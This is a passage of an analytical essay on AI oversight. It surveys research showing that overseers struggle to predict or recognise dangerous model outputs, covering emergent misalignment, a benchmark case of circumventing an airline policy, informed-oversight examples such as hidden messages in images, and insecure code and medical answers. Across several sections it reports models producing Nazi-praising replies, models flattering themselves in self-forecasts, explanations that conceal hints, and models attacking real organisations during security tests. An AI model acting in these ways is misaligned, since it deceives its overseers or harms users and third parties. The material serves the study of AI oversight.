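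Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist and Aaronson's wife, had worked towards a proof for as long as he had known her. She said that the AI's proof invents a completely new construction. Her judgement deserves more weight than that of a reviewer who spends half an hour on an unfamiliar proposal, because she knew the earlier attempts in detail. But she gave it very soon after the release, when, according to Aaronson, humans had apparently understood almost none of the proofs. She also found the text unclear and complained that it mentioned a lot of previous work without discussing it enough. Specialists may yet trace parts of the construction to that work, as they did with the unit distance proof.

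OpenAI released the proof with a version in Lean, a language that lets a computer check every step. Jiang, Liang and colleagues (2026) stress in *From Solvers to Research* that such a check can't establish whether a result is new. Here the problem's history is better evidence. Perhaps only one person had ever looked for a solution to some of the obscure Erdős problems, but many specialists had tried to prove this conjecture and would have noticed a published proof. We can therefore be confident that the proof as a whole was new, even if some of its parts were not.

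The release was not a complete surprise either. Quanta Magazine's *As AI Closed In on ‘Unique Games’ Proof, Researchers Raced to Beat* (2026) reports that three computer scientists hurried to publish a milestone result because of rumours that an AI proof was coming. People who had heard the rumours could expect a proof without knowing how it would work.

### How often does an earlier source turn up?

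Tao started a public wiki to keep track of AI contributions to the Erdős problems. Jiang and colleagues counted its entries, using data up to 30 June 2026. In three of its categories, the wiki labels human involvement "non-significant":

- For 57 problems, nobody had identified comparable literature.
- For 24 problems, people identified comparable literature afterwards.
- For 37 problems, people already knew of comparable literature.

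The first two categories contain 81 problems for which no comparable literature was known at the outset. People later found such literature for 24 of them, or 30 per cent. This is only a rough guide to how often apparently new results have precedents, because the wiki's editors select what to include, the categories overlap, and some entries describe partial, incorrect or unverified solutions. The wiki also doesn't record how many problems people tried without success, so the counts can't give a success rate.

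The figure of 57 may fall as people find more sources. Some of the solutions without an exact precedent also stay close to earlier work. Barreto, who helped obtain several with GPT-5.2 Pro, stresses that they closely follow arguments people had already made.

### How much surprise tells us

Experts' surprise is evidence of novelty only if new results surprise them more often than forgotten ones do. Suppose experts are surprised by 90 per cent of new results and 60 per cent of forgotten ones. If a result was equally likely to be either, their surprise raises the probability that it is new only from 50 to 60 per cent. The October 2025 solutions show that forgotten results can attract attention. How thoroughly people have searched for a solution is a better guide, so the unit distance and Unique Games proofs are stronger evidence of novelty than anything in the DeepMind study.

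These two proofs and the solution to Problem 1196 show that AI systems can produce results that are new, at least as a whole. They don't show that a model can do so by imitation alone, because current models are also trained with reinforcement learning, and developers often select among their outputs. Aletheia's checker rejected 488 of its 700 responses before any human graded them. OpenAI posed about 4,000 problems to get its 372 families of results. If a model finds a proof once in a thousand attempts and a reliable checker discards the failures, together they can produce a proof that any single attempt would be very unlikely to find.

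Barreto and Price noticed that GPT-5.2 made little progress when they told it that a problem's answer was unknown, so they learned to make the problem sound easier than it was. The model may have been imitating human writing, in which a solution rarely follows the statement that a problem is unsolved. A fairer test of imitation would give a base model the same problems, number of attempts and checker.

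## Can overseers predict what a model will do?

The mathematicians described their surprise after seeing the proofs. A few studies have instead asked for forecasts beforehand, usually of whether a model will succeed at a task. Such forecasts don't predict how the model will act, just as a teacher may be sure that a pupil will fail an exam without knowing what the pupil will write. They are of limited use to overseers who want to block a harmful action, because those overseers need to know which action to block.

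### Predicting success

People usually judge what a model can do from the few answers they have seen. *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?* (Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan, 2024) measured how people extend those judgements to new questions. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed language model was to answer a question correctly. They then saw how a model had answered a different question, and could revise their estimate. The study collected 18,972 of these judgements on questions from 79 tasks.

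For most random pairs of questions, participants did not change their estimate. When they did, they sometimes changed it in the wrong direction. For example, people who saw a model solve a puzzle about footballers swapping positions became more confident that it would solve an almost identical puzzle, but Meta's Llama-2 solved the first and failed the second.

A better model can give worse results because people choose what to ask it. Vafa and colleagues imagine one model that can do only arithmetic and another that can also do multivariable calculus, but not single-variable calculus, which is easier. The second model is at least as good on every question. But a user who sees it solve a hard calculus problem may trust it with all of mathematics. If they ask equal numbers of arithmetic, single-variable and multivariable questions, a third of the answers will be wrong, while someone who uses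 the first model only for arithmetic will get no wrong answers.

To test real models, the researchers trained a program to reproduce the participants' judgements and compared its confidence with the answers of eight models. OpenAI's GPT-4 had the best score, 0.57 out of 1, when trusting a wrong answer counted the same as doubting a right one, but the worst score when trusting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much.

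That reversal was small, because at the second setting all eight scores lay between 0.379 and 0.392. This setting puts nearly all the weight on questions that a model gets wrong, so the score is almost the same as people's average doubt about the model on those questions. On average, people would therefore have given every model, weak or strong, a little over a 60 per cent chance of being right on questions it got wrong. These models are long out of date, and people have had much more practice with language models since.

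Statistical programs have also had trouble with this task. In *PredictaBoard*, Pacchiardi, Voudouris and colleagues (2025) trained simple programs called assessors to read a question and predict whether a particular model would answer it correctly, without seeing the answer. They paired each of 41 models with 12 types of assessor. Given one question that the model got right and one that it got wrong, an assessor guessing at random would rate the first as more likely to be answered correctly half the time. Most of the assessors did little better, and only a few reached about 70 per cent.

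Pacchiardi and colleagues illustrate why predictability matters by comparing two self-driving cars. One always detects pedestrians by day but often misses them at night. The other has a better record overall but fails at random. The first car is safer because its driver knows when to take over. The researchers therefore measured what share of questions a user could still give a model after an assessor filtered out the risky ones. The best pairs of model and assessor kept a good share when the user accepted errors in a fifth of the answers, but far fewer when the user accepted errors in only a tenth. The assessors were deliberately basic, so more sophisticated ones might do better.

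Newer work suggests that overseers can predict fairly well which subjects a model will score low in from the results of several other models. *Strangers to Themselves* (Blandfort and Pawar, 2026) compared how often models answered questions correctly in different academic subjects. A given model's performance had a correlation of 0.83 with the average performance of the other models, because models mostly score low in the same subjects.

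### Predicting behaviour from other behaviour

Models are much less alike in how they act. Blandfort and Pawar also studied eight tests of behaviour, including tests of whether models cheat on tasks, lie under pressure or break a company's rules. In a test of sycophancy, for example, they measured how often a model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and whether a forecaster could predict the subjects in which it would do so most. They used twelve model versions from six developers and compared fifteen forecasting methods. The table gives the average correlation for seven of these methods across the tests, including the one on academic subjects.

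| Basis of the forecast | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The model describes itself, given only a description of the situation | 0.04 |
| The model predicts its own behaviour from its record in other conditions | 0.19 |
| Another model makes the prediction from the same record | 0.28 |
| The model predicts its own behaviour after seeing the exact test questions | 0.24 |
| The model sees the questions and predicts "capable AI agents in general" | 0.28 |
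| Other models see the questions and predict their own behaviour | 0.35 |
| Average measured behaviour of the other models | 0.53 |

An overseer learns very little by asking a model what it would do. Models' answers about themselves were no more accurate than their answers about AI in general, and they were more flattering. On tests where a high rate is harmful, models estimated their own rates to be 15 percentage points lower than those of a generic AI. The three most advanced models in the study were not detectably better at describing themselves. Blandfort and Pawar think models may have learned a general picture of AI assistants from text about them, which would make these self-descriptions typical of the training data without being true of the model.

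Training a model on records of its own behaviour helped in some cases, but it also changed that behaviour, so the trained model could end up describing how it used to act.

The best forecast in the table came from measuring other models, which requires running the same test on them first. It also worked poorly for some kinds of behaviour. On two measures from τ²-bench, a test in which models act as customer-service agents, the correlation between the other models' average and a model's behaviour was 0.38 on one and −0.09 on the other, so the average didn't help predict the second.

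Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, got much better results by predicting a model's decisions from its answers to related questions. They gave nine models 500 cases in each of three areas: screening patients for kidney disease, identifying the werewolf in a party game, and forecasting the results of social science experiments. For each case, the method worked as follows:

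1. They asked the model sixteen questions about the same uncertain fact, such as whether a certain player is the werewolf. Three asked how probable it was, and thirteen asked for a decision, such as whether to vote the player out.
2. A statistical program took some of the answers and inferred a single number between 0 and 1, which stood for how strongly the model seemed to believe the fact.
3. The program used that number to predict the remaining answers.

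The program ranked pairs of cases correctly 80 to 95 per cent of the time for the most capable models. It did much worse with weaker models, whose answers were less consistent with one another. Predictions for the strongest models stayed accurate even when the program had been trained on different areas and differently worded decisions. For the best models, a single question asking for a probability gave more than 90 per cent of the predictive power of all the other answers together.

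This result seems compatible with Blandfort and Pawar's finding that asking a model is nearly useless, because they asked about the models' own habits, while Smolin and Wilder asked about the patient or the player. A model may give a probability that fits its later decisions and still fail to estimate accurately how often it gives in to an objection.

Even the consistent models varied from one attempt to the next. Smolin and Wilder had two models reason about the same case several times, then asked for a probability repeatedly after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers came from differences between the pieces of reasoning. An overseer can therefore predict a decision better by questioning the model in the same conversation than by questioning a fresh copy.

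Neither study used human forecasters. The experimenters had also chosen the possible outcomes (the classes, in the terms used earlier for surprisal) in advance: the model would vote for a player or not, and give in to an objection or not. Overseers often don't have a list of possible outcomes, and the most surprising outputs may be ones that nobody would have put on it.

### A forecast recorded before the result

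Researchers rarely collect forecasts of a surprising result before publishing it, but Owain Evans's team did so in 2025. Evans, who directs the research group Truthful AI, describes the work on the podcast AXRP (2025). The team trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which a user asks for ordinary code and the assistant supplies code with security holes, without mentioning them. The model then behaved badly in conversations unrelated to code. When asked which historical figures it would invite to dinner, for example, it sometimes chose leading Nazis. It gave such answers about 6 per cent of the time on questions the team had fixed in advance, and 20 per cent of the time on eight questions selected because they brought out the effect. The team called the effect *emergent misalignment*.

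The researchers found this by accident. In an earlier project, they had trained the same kind of model to see whether it could report that it wrote insecure code. They also asked it to rate how well aligned it was with human values, and it gave itself a low score. Jan Betley, a team member, wondered whether the score was accurate and began asking the model open-ended questions. The low score was the first clue, even though a model's description of itself is a flawed forecast of its behavior.

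Before releasing the result, the team surveyed AI researchers who didn't know about it. According to Evans, quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, participants read a long list of plausible experimental results, including the real ones, and rated how surprising each would be. They found the real results highly surprising, especially the mentions of Hitler and the hostility to humans.

Mixing in other results was a good precaution, because participants could not tell which ones they were supposed to find surprising. But the survey made their task easier than an overseer's, because someone who reads "the model praises Hitler" on a list only has to judge whether it is plausible, while a test designer has to think of it. Daniel Filan, who interviewed Evans for AXRP, said it would not have occurred to him to test for it. However, Evans later called the study a "little survey" in an interview with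 80,000 Hours, and ratings of surprise are not probabilities, so they don't show how unlikely participants thought the result was.

After the team announced the result, some people online said it was obvious. Their claims are hard to assess because they had not written down their forecasts. Colin Fraser, a commenter quoted in *On Emergent Misalignment*, said that he had predicted the result and was still surprised. According to the post, he had predicted that interfering with some of a model's preferences would affect others in unpredictable ways. That was correct, but it would not have led anyone to check the model's views on Hitler. Another commenter had expected the model to become generally less capable and to volunteer to hack things.

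### Was the surprising behaviour typical?

Evans has suggested an explanation that would make the result less strange relative to the pre-training data. A language model trained as an assistant is in effect playing a character, and the new training examples show that character acting maliciously. The training could make the assistant malicious only when writing code, or malicious in general. Evans told 80,000 Hours that the first personality would be very weird and would not appear in the pre-training data, so the second has a higher prior probability.

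Suppose the corpus makes the generally malicious character a thousand times as probable as the one that is malicious only about code. Both characters would write the insecure code in the training examples, so examples of this kind would not change the ratio, however many were added.

If this is right, the behaviour was fairly typical of the corpus, given what the training examples showed, yet researchers did not foresee it. Everyone who took the survey was familiar with the villains in the corpus, but it had not occurred to the researchers that insecure code would lead a model to imitate those villains.

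The team's other experiments give the explanation some support. The same training with secure code did not have this effect, and most of the misbehaviour disappeared when the users in the examples asked for insecure code for a computer security class. But the explanation alone does not show why the model is malicious in only a fifth of its answers and pleasant in the rest. Evans suggests that the model keeps its original helpful character because the coding examples look so unlike ordinary conversation, and because the training stops changing the model once it reliably writes insecure code. He also says he knows of no theory that predicted the effect, and an explanation devised afterwards can be made to fit the results.

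Later experiments suggest that the details are hard to predict too. In *An Emergent Mirage* (2026), researchers made models misbehave in this way and then found that a few good examples seemed to correct them almost immediately. Much of the apparent correction came from a difference in response length. After the researchers evened out the lengths, the models could again go back and forth between good and bad behaviour. Anyone forecasting the effect of a training set would therefore have to consider properties as trivial as length. *Emergent Misalignment Is Not Magical* (2026) criticises even the follow-up studies for mostly presenting their findings as coincidental discoveries, with no common principle behind the experiments.

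The effect has surprised developers even after they knew about it. Evans told 80,000 Hours about models that Anthropic had trained to answer every request, including harmful ones. Anthropic uses such models internally to test how dangerous a model without safeguards could be. The models Evans described also had some malicious tendencies of their own, which Anthropic had not intended and did not notice at first.

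One possible remedy is to train models to make these forecasts. *Training model to predict its own generalization* describes models trained to answer questions such as what would happen if they were trained on certain examples. They predicted emergent misalignment and changes in preferences about trivia better than models without this training. The researchers class both as "less surprising" and have not tested the method on cases that are hard to predict, partly because they don't have enough of them. Emergent misalignment now counts as one of the easier cases, although researchers surveyed before the result was released found it very surprising.

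### The airline ticket

In emergent misalignment, the overseers had changed the model without knowing what the change would do. An ordinary task can also produce an output that nobody planned for. *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5*, Anthropic's announcement of a model released in November 2025, describes an example from τ²-bench. The model plays an airline's service agent, and a distressed customer wants to move a trip by two days. The customer has a basic economy ticket, and the airline's written policy prohibits changes to flights on such tickets. The expected response in the test is a refusal.

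Claude Opus 4.5 instead found two rules that together allowed the change. One lets any customer, including those in basic economy, pay to change cabins on the same flights. The other lets customers in higher classes change their flights. The model therefore proposed upgrading the ticket and then changing the flights. It wrote that this would cost the customer more but was "a legitimate path within the policy". The benchmark scored the attempt as a failure because, according to Anthropic, this way of helping was unanticipated.

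A correct forecast of whether a model will succeed at a task can still be wrong about what the model will do. If somebody had predicted that the model would fail this task by giving in to a distressed customer and breaking the rules, their prediction would have matched the score but not the model's behaviour. The designers seem to have considered two possibilities, that the model would refuse or that it would break the policy, and it did neither.

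However, the failing score shows only that the solution was "unanticipated" in the sense that nobody allowed for it when they wrote the benchmark's answer key. The designers might not have given it a low probability if asked, because the key records what a model *ought* to do, and they may have expected many models to do something else.

The solution may not have been new to the corpus. Paying for a better ticket to escape the restrictions on a cheap one is an obvious thing to try, so travellers may well know about it already. But the model didn't need to have read about it. In the reasoning that Anthropic quotes, the model goes through the options in the policy, finds the rule about cabins and combines it with the rule about flights. This is good evidence that it worked out the solution from the policy, though, as with the rediscovered proofs, written reasoning can't rule out some influence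 from training.

The overseer surprised by the clock-repair tactic had never learned the trade, but these overseers needed no specialist knowledge, because both rules were in the policy that came with their test. They could have found the route by checking every pair of permitted actions, but the number of combinations grows quickly as sequences get longer. A policy with 20 permitted actions allows 380 ordered pairs of different actions and 6,840 ordered triples.

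Anthropic presents the solution as insightful and legitimate, but adds that in other contexts a clever path around an intended restriction could count as reward hacking. Which description fits depends on the purpose of the airline's rule. The model did what the airline would have hoped if the rule was meant to sell more expensive tickets to people who need flexibility, but it found a loophole if the rule was meant to keep passengers on their original flights. The written policy doesn't settle which was intended, so an overseer who had foreseen the solution might still not have known whether to block it.

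### Foreseeability in law

In 2026, models from several developers entered real organisations' computer systems during security tests. The testers expected the models to try to break into computers, because that was their task, but did not intend them to attack real organisations. This could have happened without new methods. Security specialists have written about ways of breaking into computers for decades, and a model can use a well-known method against a target that nobody had in mind.

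In November 2026, California sued OpenAI over one of these incidents, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A court considering this allegation has to ask what the developer could reasonably have expected. Whether the model's method appeared in its training data is at most indirect evidence of this. A reasonable developer may not know about a method even if it is common in the corpus. A developer can also foresee an attack by a completely new method if it knows that the model is capable of attacks and can reach the internet.

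Courts also have to decide how precisely someone must have been able to foresee an event to be liable for it. In *Hughes v Lord Advocate* (1963), a British negligence case, workers left a manhole unattended with paraffin lamps around it. A boy knocked a lamp into the hole, causing an explosion that burned him badly. Nobody could have been expected to foresee the explosion, but the House of Lords held that it was enough that a lamp might foreseeably burn a child. By similar reasoning, a developer might be liable for a break-in even if it couldn't have predicted the steps the model would take.

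## How can a typical output be dangerous without overseers noticing?

Overseers who fail to anticipate an output can still stop it if they recognise what it is when it appears, as they would with the thread and the swollen finger. They will miss the danger if the output looks ordinary and only a specialist would see why it is dangerous. The training data may explain the danger many times, but in terms that mean little to non-specialists.

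Overseers can anticipate a kind of output and still fail to recognise an instance of it. People who supervise a coding model expect some of its programs to have security holes, but few could say which ones. Suppose an overseer gives a probability of 0.99 to "working login code", and the model produces working login code with a security hole. The surprisal is only about 0.01 bits, because the overseer can't tell secure login code from insecure and has put both in the same class. An overseer who examined only surprising outputs would therefore miss this one.

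### The informed oversight problem

In 2016, the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano called a version of this difficulty the *informed oversight problem*. An overseer who trains a system by rewarding its outputs gets good results only if they can tell which outputs are good, but the system may be using information the overseer doesn't have.

Christiano's example is plagiarism, which Saunders sets in a library in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The system must write an original critical essay and can draw on the library's books, but the overseer has time to look at only a small fraction of them. A copied essay may read as well as an original one, so an overseer who hasn't read the source will reward both. The copied essay is as typical of the library as an output can be, but the overseer takes it for something new. The specialists who praised reworded research proposals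 had the same problem.

Saunders proposes that the overseer compare the essay with a random selection of books and impose a penalty that grows as the chance of detection shrinks. If the selection includes the source one time in 1,000, a penalty of 1,000 times the gain makes copying a net loss on average. This deterrent works only if the system can detect when it is copying. Saunders points out that an uncertain system might avoid Shakespeare and write about an obscure blog post, because an essay on Shakespeare is more likely to resemble an existing book by accident. The overseer must also be able to recognise the copy when shown the source. That is realistic for plagiarism, but a layperson with the right medical textbook open may still not see what is wrong with medical advice.

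An overseer who is cleverer than the system may still be unable to tell whether its output is good. In an example from *Informed oversight* (jessicat, 2016), a system fills in part of a Sudoku grid, and its answer is good if it can be extended to a complete solution. The puzzle must have many solutions, because a clever overseer could solve a puzzle with only one and compare the answers. The system works out a complete solution and hands over part of it. The overseer can find other solutions, but most of them won't match that part, and a mismatch doesn't show that the system's answer is bad. The overseer is missing the rest of the system's grid.

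An unsigned reply on Arbital's *Informed oversight*, a copy of the same article, notes that in this case the system can justify its answer by showing the whole grid, which anyone can check in a minute or two. The overseer can reward it for doing so. In the article's other, harder example, the overseer wants pictures of cats that contain no hidden messages. Revealing a message proves that a picture is bad, but there is no short proof that a picture is clean, so the overseer has to give every cat picture the same score.

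If graders give good and bad outputs the same score, training preserves the model's existing flaws, because KL-penalised training favours one response over another only if their rewards differ. If 40 per cent of a model's programs have a flaw and graders score them the same as the rest, 40 per cent will still have it after training. If the flawed programs look slightly better to graders, perhaps because they are shorter, the share will rise.

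### Insecure code

The best evidence that typical outputs can contain dangers non-specialists miss comes from software. Language models learn from public code, which contains many security holes. Jahanshahi and Mockus (2025), in *Cracks in The Stack*, examined the Stack v2, a large collection of code for training language models. They compared its files with the histories of nearly all public projects to find files that somebody had later corrected. Even a cleaned version of the collection, with about 87 million files, contained code affected by 6,947 publicly catalogued vulnerabilities. This count shows that the flaws are present but doesn't measure how probable they are in a given context, and the collection may well contain many of the corrections too.

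Pearce, Ahmad and colleagues (2021), in *Asleep at the Keyboard?*, tested how often GitHub Copilot, an early assistant, wrote such flaws. They prepared 89 unfinished programs in which a naive completion could create a security hole, and Copilot completed each one up to 25 times. Of the 1,689 usable programs, about 40 per cent were vulnerable. The researchers chose risky situations, so this figure is not the rate for code in general. They attribute the flaws to such a model writing the most likely completion, which need not be the best one.

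One of their illustrations is a shopping-list program in which the user enters the number of items and the program reserves enough memory for them. The program never checks that the number is reasonable, but it works for anyone who wants ten items, and most people would see nothing wrong with it. The variable can't hold negative numbers, so if somebody enters −1, a typical computer turns it into about 4.3 billion.

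In *Newer and Bigger, but Safer?*, Santos de Moura, Matuschek and colleagues (2026) compared 32 models from seven families, including three successive releases from each, on 119 short programming tasks. In every family, the newest release produced more code that both worked and was secure than the oldest did. But every family also produced some code that worked and failed the security tests, and some of the newest models had problems with memory and whole-number arithmetic that their predecessors had handled.

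In *Last Secure Code Benchmark*, Wu, Ge and colleagues (2026) set harder tasks based on 150 real vulnerabilities. They removed the vulnerable code from each project, along with varying amounts of the surrounding code, and asked AI agents to write the missing part from a description that never mentioned security. Hidden tests then checked whether the new code worked and whether a known attack succeeded against it.

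The six agents produced working code for between 73.6 and 91.3 per cent of the tasks. The best of them, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, produced working and secure code for only 25.1 per cent. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was close behind, and about 72 per cent of its working programs were insecure. On a different set of tasks, *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (2025) reported 79.3 per cent for the best agent it tested. These figures probably overstate the problem for everyday code, because Wu and colleagues chose places where human programmers had made mistakes and favoured the harder ones.

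Some of the insecure code was typical in the strongest sense, since it copied existing code. Security experts examined 120 failed attempts and found that GPT-5.6 Sol often reproduced the original project's code from memory, including the vulnerability. Claude Fable 5 reproduced code word for word more often than any other model. Typicality doesn't explain every failure, because other models wrote their own code and left out the defences, for example by declaring a security check and never using it.

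In one case, Kimi K3 had to rebuild a component that reads uploaded files in YAML, a common format for settings. It used the standard loading command, wrote 33 checks of its own and passed all 14 hidden tests of whether the component worked. It failed all four security tests, because the standard command also creates whatever kinds of object the file's tags specify. Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol used a restricted version of the command and passed. A reviewer who didn't know the library would see a line that loads a file in both versions, and might prefer the simpler standard command.

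Security expertise is not always enough to spot the problem. The agents did best at preventing memory errors, where 34.3 per cent of attempts were both working and secure, because the defence is usually a check within the code itself. For vulnerabilities that reveal information to the wrong people, the figure was 0.7 per cent. To recognise such a vulnerability, a reviewer has to know who is supposed to see the data, which may not be written down anywhere in the project.

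The surrounding project can make a flaw more typical in context. Sun, Mündler-Sasahara and colleagues (2026), in *Coding Agents Propagate Vulnerabilities in Code Bases*, gave agents 20 pairs of identical tasks in real projects, with similar code elsewhere in the project less secure for one task than for the other. On average, the share of secure solutions was 35.4 percentage points lower when the existing code was less secure. When agents wrote a whole new application from a detailed specification, insecure applications in the same project lowered the share by an average of only 3.4 points compared with having none there.

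When Sun and colleagues asked the agents to review their own flawed code, the agents identified the vulnerability in 69.9 per cent of cases. So the agents could usually recognise the flaws they had written. Overseers could have learned of most of these flaws by asking for a review, but they would have needed a reason to ask.

### What developers noticed in their own code

In *Understanding the Impact of AI Code Assistants on Security API Usage*, Mousavi, Islam and colleagues (2026) studied whether professional developers recognise such flaws. They recruited 44 people with at least a year's experience programming in Java, and told them their code would be assessed for security as well as correctness. Each developer did one task with Copilot, running on OpenAI's GPT-4o, and another without AI. One task was to connect securely to a server, and the other to get permission to read a user's Gmail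 account.

None of the working programs was fully secure, with or without Copilot. For instance, every program for the server task failed to check that the server's certificate belonged to the intended server. This is like confirming that a passport is genuine without looking at the photograph. After each task, the developers rated how much they agreed with the statement that they had solved it securely. They disagreed with it only 11 times across both tasks.

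The developers who worked without AI did no better, so these mistakes are not unique to language models. But on the harder Gmail task, 20 of 22 developers with Copilot wrote a working program, compared with 10 of 22 without it. A program that doesn't run can't leak email, so by helping developers get past visible errors, Copilot also produced more working programs with hidden ones.

### Medical answers

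Medical advice raises the same problem for people who have no specialist training. Shekar, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2024), in *People over trust AI-generated medical responses*, took 150 questions from a website where doctors answer the public and had OpenAI's GPT-3 answer them. Four physicians rated each AI answer as accurate, possibly accurate or inaccurate. Based on their combined ratings, 56 per cent of the answers had high accuracy and 44 per cent low accuracy.

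The researchers then selected 30 answers of each kind and 30 written by doctors. Nearly 100 members of the public each read ten of these answers without knowing the source, and said whether each one was valid and how much they trusted it.

| Source of the answer | Judged valid by lay readers | Average trust (1 to 5) |
|---|---|---|
| AI, high accuracy according to physicians | 95% | 4.26 |
| AI, low accuracy according to physicians | 87% | 4.06 |
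| Doctors | 81% | 3.85 |

Lay readers would therefore make a very poor filter. If they had screened all 150 AI answers, approving them at these rates, about 42 per cent of the approved answers would have been low-accuracy, hardly less than the original 44 per cent. Participants were also about as inclined to follow the low-accuracy advice as the rest.

GPT-3 is obsolete, and its successors give far fewer wrong answers. The physicians' ratings are also questionable. In a follow-up, physicians who knew which answers came from an AI rated them lower than the doctors' answers, while physicians who didn't know rated the two about equally. The four original physicians knew which answers were the AI's, so some of the "low accuracy" answers may have been better than their label. The lay readers may therefore have been less mistaken than the table suggests, though that wouldn't explain why they rated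 the doctors' answers lowest.

Physicians can also fail to notice a wrong answer if it looks well supported. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) reports that 46 physicians answered 70.8 per cent of questions correctly on their own and 82.6 per cent with a language model's help. Their answers changed for the better nearly five times as often as for the worse. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept their own answer 92 per cent of the time if the model's advice had no supporting citation, and only 35 per cent of the time if it had one.

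The model's explanation may not reveal the problem either. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026), in *Faithful or Just Plausible?*, gave three models medical examination questions with a hint that named a wrong answer. The models chose that answer 74 to 85 per cent of the time. When explaining that choice, Claude mentioned the hint about half the time, and ChatGPT and Gemini almost never did. If the explanation left out the hint, a reader would have seen only a medical argument for the wrong answer.

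### How far skilled outsiders fall short

General ability and internet access do little to replace specialist training. In *GPQA* (2023), Rein, Hou and colleagues had specialists write several hundred multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. Other specialists in the same field answered 65 per cent correctly. People who had or were working towards doctorates in other fields answered 34 per cent correctly, despite spending more than half an hour on each question with full use of the web.

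Each question had four options, so guessing would get about 25 per cent right. If people guessed whenever they didn't know, the outsiders knew about 12 per cent of the answers and the specialists about 53 per cent. The gap is probably smaller for ordinary questions, because the researchers wanted questions that were hard to look up. Judging an answer that comes with an explanation may also be easier than finding the answer, unless the explanation is persuasive and wrong.

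Rein and colleagues created the test to study how people could supervise AI systems whose knowledge exceeds their own. This was mostly a future concern at the time, since OpenAI's GPT-4 scored 39 per cent. Leading models have since passed 90 per cent on the hardest part of the test. A skilled outsider who reviews such a model's answers in these subjects is now much less likely than the model to answer correctly.

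Whoever applies a rule against serious help with biological or chemical weapons has to tell such help from textbook material. A reviewer without training in the field can approve something dangerous because it looks routine, or block harmless coursework because it sounds alarming. Test designers can avoid part of the problem by having specialists write questions and answers in advance, as Li, Pan and colleagues did for the WMDP benchmark (2024), so that scoring needs no expertise. But such a test measures what a model knows, and can't show whether a particular answer in a conversation is dangerous.

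### Is checking easier than producing?

One might object that overseers don't need foresight or deep expertise, because checking work is usually easier than producing it. People who can't solve a hard Sudoku can check a finished one, and a computer can check a proof that no mathematician expected. Overseers could then let the model produce any output and reject the bad results.

This works well when the overseer can spot errors on inspection and undo them. If a model books the wrong hotel, the traveller sees it in the confirmation and cancels. If it suggests a useless way to open a jar, the user can see that the lid hasn't come off. Much everyday use is like this, which is one reason people get so much value from models whose outputs they couldn't have predicted.

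But the same output can be easy to check in one respect and hard in another. The developers Mousavi and colleagues describe could tell whether their program worked by running it. To check its security, they would have had to know which attacks exist and which protections were missing. The objection holds for checking whether a program works but not for checking whether it is secure, and confirming that it works can make people more confident about its security too.

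A successful attack proves that a program is insecure, but a program that survives every attack in a test may still be vulnerable to one that nobody tried. Wu and colleagues' tests could reliably identify insecure programs because the researchers already knew which vulnerability each task involved. An ordinary reviewer doesn't know this in advance.

In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Christiano said that when nobody can follow a design, overseers must either approve it anyway or reject it and give up a large range of useful options. Rejecting whatever they don't understand also doesn't help in the cases that matter most here, because overseers must first notice that they don't understand. Most of the developers Mousavi and colleagues studied believed that their code was secure, and the physicians who gave up correct answers presumably found the cited advice convincing.

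Asking for security in general terms helps, but not enough. When Wu and colleagues added to every task a sentence asking for code without plausible vulnerabilities, the share of GPT-5.6 Sol's programs that both worked and were secure rose from 24.7 to 46.2 per cent. Mousavi and colleagues returned to the Copilot conversations and asked for a review based on security best practices. Copilot corrected 13 of 14 cases of outdated or unspecified encryption standards, but only 42 per cent of the missing certificate checks. It also didn't mention several standard protections that were missing from all the Gmail programs. A developer who already knew about those protections could have asked for them by name.

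Reviewers' experience may also become a worse guide, because it has taught them where people tend to go wrong. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026) warns that AI systems doing safety research are likely to make errors unlike human ones, and may offer solutions based on arguments that people can't evaluate. This concern applies less to flaws copied from human code, which at least some specialists have seen before.

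A competent check cannot prevent harm if it comes too late. *The Invisible Risks of AI-Generated Health Information* (DeVerna, Yan and colleagues, 2026) describes a 60-year-old man who wanted to remove chloride from his diet. After consulting ChatGPT, he replaced his table salt, sodium chloride, with sodium bromide. He was hospitalised with paranoia and hallucinations caused by bromide poisoning. His doctors recognised the danger of the substitution, but they learned of it only after days of treatment, when he was well enough to describe it.

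Nobody recovered the conversation, so we can't know what ChatGPT wrote. It may have named bromide as a substitute for chloride without making clear that this doesn't apply to food. Sodium bromide has uses in water treatment, so such a statement could be ordinary in writing about chemicals. A chemist would have asked what the man wanted the bromide for, but nobody else read the answer before he acted on it.

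Overseers may not learn from such cases either. DeVerna and colleagues point out that fluent text gives users no sign that something is wrong, so they don't complain. If a chatbot wrongly reassures someone about a symptom, that person may never connect a late diagnosis with the conversation. The developer would then have no reason to look for similar answers, and the model could go on giving them.

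How soon flawed code does harm depends on how soon people start using it. A company can repair an insecure program before anyone attacks it, but it can't take back customer records that somebody has already copied. Sun and colleagues cite a 2026 survey of more than 15,000 professional developers, in which 68 per cent used coding agents daily at work. They also cite a statement by Google that agents generate 75 per cent of its new code. They add that developers review a shrinking share of what agents write, so more of it will go into use before anyone who could recognise a flaw has read it.

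## What could narrow the gap between the corpus and the overseers?

Developers can narrow the gap by bringing in people or software with more knowledge of the corpus, or by removing material that their overseers couldn't judge. Some of these measures help overseers anticipate an output, some help them recognise it after it appears, and others only make it rarer.

### Hiring specialists

The most direct remedy is to hire experts, such as the clock restorer, to help oversee models. Developers now recruit professionals on a large scale, often through other companies. *Chief people officers—and Jamie Dimon—say AI can’t learn ‘human skills.’* (Angelo, 2026) describes one of these companies, Mercor, which hired 30,000 contractors in 2025 and advertised for financial analysts, linguists, astronomers and soccer commentators. The contractors grade a model's attempts at small tasks, such as drafting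 a legal brief, against a rubric, which is a detailed list of criteria. In January 2026, Mercor's website listed payments to experts of about $2 million a day. By August, the figure was more than $4 million, according to The Star's *The work of helping AI destroy work* (2026).

A rubric lets people apply some of a specialist's knowledge without having it themselves. For example, the server programs in the Copilot study were missing a certificate check. A security engineer who anticipates this mistake can write the check down once as a criterion, and graders who would never have thought of it can then recognise the mistake in thousands of programs.

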